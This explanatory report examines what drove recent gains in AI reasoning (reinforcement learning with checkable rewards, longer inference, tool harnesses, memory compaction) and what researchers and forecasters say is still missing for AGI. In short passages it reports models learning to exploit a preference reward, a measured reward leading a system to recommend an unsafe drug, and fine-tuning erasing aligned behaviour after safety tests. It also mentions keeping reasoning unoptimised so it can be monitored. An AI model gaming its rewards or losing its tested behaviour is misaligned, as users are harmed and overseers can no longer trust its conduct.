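A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can do more computation on a problem by writing more tokens before it answers. OpenAI trained its o1 model to do this well, again with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of AIME problems and o1 solved 74%. o1's score rose to 83% when it gave its most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose the answer from 1,000 attempts.

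The jump from 12% to 74% reflects both training and longer thinking, while the gains beyond 74% come only from extra computation at answer time. A version of o1 with more programming training showed a similar effect on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when allowed 10,000.

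In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. With answers of the same length, the reasoning model did only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. This evidence suggests that early RLVR mainly made long reasoning productive, and users pay for that reasoning each time they use the model.

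### Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning

Ord then asked how much models would improve with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used for answering (*inference*). On both, accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points each time the computation grew tenfold. A hundredfold increase in inference computation raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

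Ord took the second slope to be half the first. The same gain then needs twice as many tenfold increases, which means that

increase in reinforcement learning = (increase in inference)²

A 100-fold increase in inference thus improves accuracy about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, and a threefold increase in inference about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The 10,000 is a round number; the readings from the o1 chart give about 4,000. A later OpenAI chart, on which accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, gives about 7,000.

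Ord offered two more checks. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its performance with a third of the tokens, as the formula predicts. GPT-5 also matched o3 with a third of the tokens, but this is weaker support because Ord inferred that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning from the pattern he was testing.

Pretraining seems to improve models much more efficiently than reinforcement learning does. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the last. Earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference or, by Ord's formula, a million times as much reinforcement learning.

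At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to the total computation used in training, because they had been using so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other leading developers were close. He expected scaling up reinforcement learning to produce perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before it became too expensive.

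The main published reply is *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, but it considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with little information about the training. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

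The objection about algorithms is serious because the estimate depends heavily on the slope. If a better algorithm doubled the slope, matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning instead of a 10,000-fold one. Ord's figure is therefore better read as a description of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025, measured mostly on one kind of exam, than as a general law.

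Epoch AI also doubts that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach a similar score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year, but warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than on other work.

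### Tools, training environments and teams

A model can't find out what a file contains or whether its code runs just by reasoning for longer. It needs software that carries out its requests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a *harness*, the code that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of the task. When a user asks for a bug fix, for example, the model replies with a command to run the tests. The harness runs the command and returns the error message, the model edits the code, and the loop continues until the tests pass.

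A training environment uses the same loop and adds a program that scores the result, which extends RLVR from single answers to whole tasks. Guo and colleagues reported that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, although they thought an environment for teaching this would be easy to build. Software engineering was harder because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 improved little on DeepSeek V3 in that area. Epoch AI believes that better and more varied environments have made reinforcement learning considerably more efficient since o1, but it offers no measurement.

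Comparing the same model with and without tools is hard, because a model has to learn to use its tools, so the version without them is usually a different model. The clearest examples of tool use come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that give the player no instructions. ARC Prize gave first place in a mid-2026 competition to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. A much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote its own software when it could. For a maze game with guards, it built one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who took the test had no code interpreter.

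Developers can also run several agents on one task. The simplest version is a vote among independent attempts, which raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% and R1-Zero's from 77.9% to 86.7%. These figures are weak evidence of how well teams perform when they divide up a long project and exchange results. A fair test would compare such a team with a single agent given the same total computation.

### Memory between steps

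The before-and-after comparison is much cleaner for memory. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had already solved open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

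OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletions with *compaction*, in which the model summarises earlier material when the record gets too long. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI reports the two changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

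Compaction is memory only in a limited sense. The model keeps notes while it works on a task, but its weights stay the same. Compaction does not provide lasting storage of what the model learns, which GPT-5 lacked entirely in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

### How far the combined recipe had come by December 2026

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. The score depends on how few actions a player needs, relative to people playing for the first time. OpenAI's models then improved very quickly:

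| Model | Month | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this was only with the adapted setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

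The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long records, much as OpenAI had done for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different setups. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement in two months. But the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with similar memory in OpenAI's test, so Astra's 99.9% depended on the model as well as the harness.

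Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

In mathematics, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Whether the two classes differ had been an open question since the late 1970s, and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

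VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a polynomial in the matrix's size. The new proofs show that the permanent requires more than a polynomial number of these operations. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

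No pretraining text contained these proofs, so the systems that found them could do more than repeat what people had already worked out. A proof checker could also have supplied rewards during training without a human judge. But a Lean version of a finished proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model that wrote it.

### What this record implies for the two readings

The evidence suggests that the recent advances in reasoning came from more than human text and human preferences. R1-Zero made its large gain in mathematics without a preference reward, and R1's preference stage added almost nothing to its mathematics performance. Human text was still essential, because R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on it. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation bring it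 out.

This doesn't prove that training on human text and preferences alone could never have gone as far. To test that, a developer would have to spend as much on this approach as the leading laboratories now spend on all their training methods, and none has a commercial reason to try.

The broad reading covers RLVR and training environments, but not everything that raised the scores. Letting a trained model make more attempts, write longer answers or keep notes also improves its results, and involves no new data or rewards.

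Dividing the credit among the ingredients is harder than it sounds, even with good measurements. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same games with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If the adapted setup comes first, it adds 61.5 points and maximum reasoning then adds 1.9. If maximum reasoning comes first, it adds 27.5 points and the adapted setup then adds 35.9. The total gain is the same, but the share due to each change depends on the order. Scores also don't rise steadily with reasoning effort, since low effort scored 17.5% on the standard setup, well below the score with no reasoning.

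Outsiders usually can't make such comparisons for training. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AGI, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that so little is known about how the system works. He expected it to do best on tasks where a program can check the answers, which would be consistent with a large role for RLVR but wouldn't prove it. DeepSeek has published far more about its methods than OpenAI, but the contents of its pretraining text remain uncertain.

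### Where human feedback still enters training

Developers have kept preference training but limited what it can affect. Guo and colleagues used the preference reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because they found that the model could learn to exploit it with longer training. The helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. OpenAI likewise chose not to train o1's private reasoning to please users or comply with company policies, so that the reasoning would remain useful for monitoring the model.

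Much of the feedback no longer comes directly from people. To train R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its own V3 model compare pairs of answers. V3 compared each pair four times with the answers in shuffled order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs where V3 clearly favoured one answer. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. People still wrote the standards for both.

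Written standards can also guide a model's reasoning. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. An early version, o1-preview, responded safely to 93% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. The two models differed in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI believes reasoning about rules works better in unfamiliar situations.

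Human judges can still find weaknesses that exams miss. When people compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Guo and colleagues also give writing as an example of a task for which it is hard to build a reliable reward. For such tasks, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and it considers larger-scale training on them an unsolved problem.

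## What researchers say is still missing

In the best-known survey on whether current methods could lead to AGI, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. Sceptics have proposed several missing ingredients, including the ability to learn on the job and a model of the physical world. Optimists reply either that nothing fundamental is missing or that AI systems will soon help to find whatever is missing.

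### What the surveys asked

AAAI's survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered the ones on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. If half the respondents answered the AGI question, random error would be only about 5 points either way. Self-selection is the bigger problem, since people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

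Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as a judgment on scaling up large language models, but the question covered all current approaches, which by 2025 included RLVR, long reasoning and tools. Anyone who doubts that all current approaches together will be enough should also doubt that human text and preference comparisons alone will be.

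The answers are also old for this field, because AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

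That error shows how badly researchers can misjudge the pace of progress, but it doesn't refute AAAI's respondents. Mathematics suits RLVR unusually well, and a system can prove theorems yet still lack something other work requires. Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Newer surveys have asked different questions. In one that Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that because current methods seem dangerously close to AGI, or for reasons unrelated to AGI.

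### Learning after deployment

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights once they release it. *Continual learning* would let the model keep learning from its work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this ability is important. He said people are valuable employees largely because they learn from small failures and pick up the context of a job over months, which a model with fixed weights can't do. He compared correcting such a model to a saxophone teacher sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong, so that no student learns to play.

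GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage supports his view. Training the model further on each day's work might fix this, but it risks making the model forget what it already knows. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT, so the problem may be manageable.

Another reply is that notes work better than the saxophone example suggests. Better record-keeping nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with no change to its weights. Notes can preserve facts and plans, but it is less clear that they can preserve a skill that takes practice. The games also last a few hours at most, so the result doesn't show whether notes would be enough for a job that lasts years.

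Continual learning would also make alignment harder. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless fine-tuning could erase aligned behaviour, so a model that keeps learning could pass its safety tests and later lose the behaviour they measured.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued against relying on human feedback in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). People usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the system can't learn a strategy that is better than the rater realises. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from what happens in the world, such as a student's exam results or a measurement of carbon dioxide.

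They allow rewards to come from people. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is feedback about a consequence, but a rater who only reads the recipe has to guess. RLHF usually relies on this second kind of judgment.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved without preference rewards, also fits the argument. But both systems worked on problems whose answers can be checked quickly and exactly. In medicine or business, one attempt can take years, and many factors affect the result.

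Human data may also be necessary at the start. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II, first imitated almost a million human games, and R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on human text. The evidence so far therefore favours adding experience to human data, and it includes no example of a general system that learned without human data.

A measured reward can be as easy to exploit as a reward model. For example, a system rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend an unsafe drug. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust which measurements the system is rewarded for, which would bring human preferences back into training at a higher level.

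### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models learn too little about the world from text. He compares them with a four-year-old child, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

2 × 10⁶ × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, and the child got it from sight alone.

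In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed that a system should learn a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change and what an action would do. The model would predict abstract features and ignore unpredictable details. When a car approaches a junction, for example, it would predict whether the car will stop and ignore how each leaf on the trees behind it will move.

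Meta tested this approach in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), training a model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model could then plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories where it had not trained. This is good evidence that a model can learn useful physics by predicting video, although moving objects across a table requires far less than general intelligence.

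The comparison in bytes is weaker evidence. Much of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence without it. AAAI's panel also doubts that watching is enough, arguing that passive video doesn't teach an agent how to act. The panel thinks interaction through a body is sufficient for learning cause and effect but "not strictly necessary".

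Language models can also build a world model when a task needs one, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a program to predict what the guards in a maze game would do. A kitchen is much harder to simulate than a maze, so this example doesn't answer LeCun's objection as it applies to physical work. How much that objection matters depends on whether the definition of AGI includes physical work.

### Generalising from few examples

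Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He illustrated this with two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career and thinks current models are more like the first. In his view, this helps explain why models with excellent test scores still make basic mistakes, such as fixing a bug by bringing back one they just removed.

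Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning than language models do. He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move quickly, but points out that they also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have helped much. He had ideas about what this better way of learning might be but would not discuss them publicly, so other researchers can't test them.

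Fine-tuning experiments only partly support his diagnosis. SFT failed when Lin, Sang and colleagues renamed the moves in Sokoban, but SFT with more varied training prompts largely fixed the problem. Some poor generalisation therefore comes from narrow training data and can be fixed without a new principle.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 challenge Sutskever's complaint more directly, because Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person to learn an unfamiliar game. But it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. His complaint is partly about that training, and learning a game quickly doesn't show that the training has become efficient.

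### Causal and symbolic reasoning

Text and video mostly record what happened, and a record of what happened can be compatible with different causes. Let x be a falling barometer and y a storm. The same observations can be written in two ways:

P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

The left side fits a world in which the barometer causes storms, and the right side fits one in which storms cause the reading. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm becomes P(y|x) in the first world but stays at P(y) in the second. We can't tell which is right from barometer and weather records alone, however many we have. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, has long argued that learning from such data cannot by itself answer questions about actions.

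This theorem is about observations, but language models also learn from text that describes experiments and their results. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues found that agents trained only to imitate an expert's experiments could later run their own and discover causal links absent from their training data. A model with tools can also experiment by changing one line of a program and rerunning it.

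Others want to add explicit rules and logic. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president during the survey, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that models could solve Olympiad problems and still fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She suggested having a neural network propose an answer and a symbolic program check its logic. In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question estimated that symbolic techniques must make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Their estimates are hard to interpret because there is no agreed way to measure such a share.

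Developers already combine neural networks with symbolic tools, as Rossi describes, both in RLVR and when language models write proofs for Lean to check. The success of these methods supports Rossi's view that neural networks benefit from such tools. It also weakens the claim that this combination is missing, unless the logic has to be part of the network itself.

### The reply that AI will find what is missing

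The simplest opposing view is that existing methods will keep working. In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep improving AI through 2028. By October 2026 all four had continued to do so, and AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, close to the 97% that Todd had forecast for 2030. The general approach has a good record so far, but rising benchmark scores can't show that abilities the benchmarks don't measure will improve too.

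Even if a new principle is needed, AI systems may speed up the search for it. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

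The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

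Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers' work. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computation. If algorithms normally supply half of it, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total without faster growth in computation, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds.

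Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computation for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra used a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour, and raised the estimate to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. But if labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, a 2.5-fold speed-up would need about 4 times the labour instead of 6.25.

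Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Cotra, who is affiliated with METR, thinks simple extrapolation from the evidence would lead to superintelligence within a year if each improvement in AI sped up the next.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research more directly. They gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing pretraining data. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. A model that reached a score in 20 hours was counted as twice as efficient as an expert who needed 40 hours to reach the same score.

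Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the same study, the quality of the models' final solutions doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Research on a missing principle would probably resemble this harder version of the problems, because nobody knows in advance how to score it.

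Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this isn't strong evidence that AI can't find a new principle. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent something.

Models do worse at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment about AI safety proposals and found that Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

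*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what scientists published the following year. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test would penalise an excellent idea that no scientist had thought of yet, so it measures resemblance to human research better than originality. Taken with the other two, the study still suggests that AI is more useful for pursuing a proposed ingredient than for choosing which one to pursue.

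### Current forecasts of AGI

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they are predicting different things:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Median of mid-2028 |
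| Nathan Benaich, State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported Hassabis's forecast, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported Legg's. Legg called his 65% estimate provisional. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity.

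Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score Benaich's prediction without a definition. By its own scoring, Benaich's report got two of its ten predictions for the previous year right, five partly right and three wrong. LEAP's definition is much easier to score. It is also much harder to meet than Legg's, because a system could in 2027 do what most people can do and still take years to beat leading experts cheaply at nearly everything.

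Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap of more than 20 years. The LEAP panel answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment appeared, and forecasts can change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, mainly because AI agents had improved faster than expected at long programming tasks.

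Hassabis and Legg know about unreleased work, but their company benefits from confidence in its progress. Todd found that experts and skilled forecasters had mostly underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18. These forecasts covered benchmarks, revenue and similar measures over a short period, so their accuracy is only weak evidence of how well anyone can predict AGI.

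These forecasts allow for any method, including ones not yet discovered, so none of them is specifically about RLHF. Hassabis said in late 2025 that AGI might need one or two more major breakthroughs. He could therefore be right about the date even if scaling up the methods of 2025 would not be enough, as most of AAAI's respondents believed.
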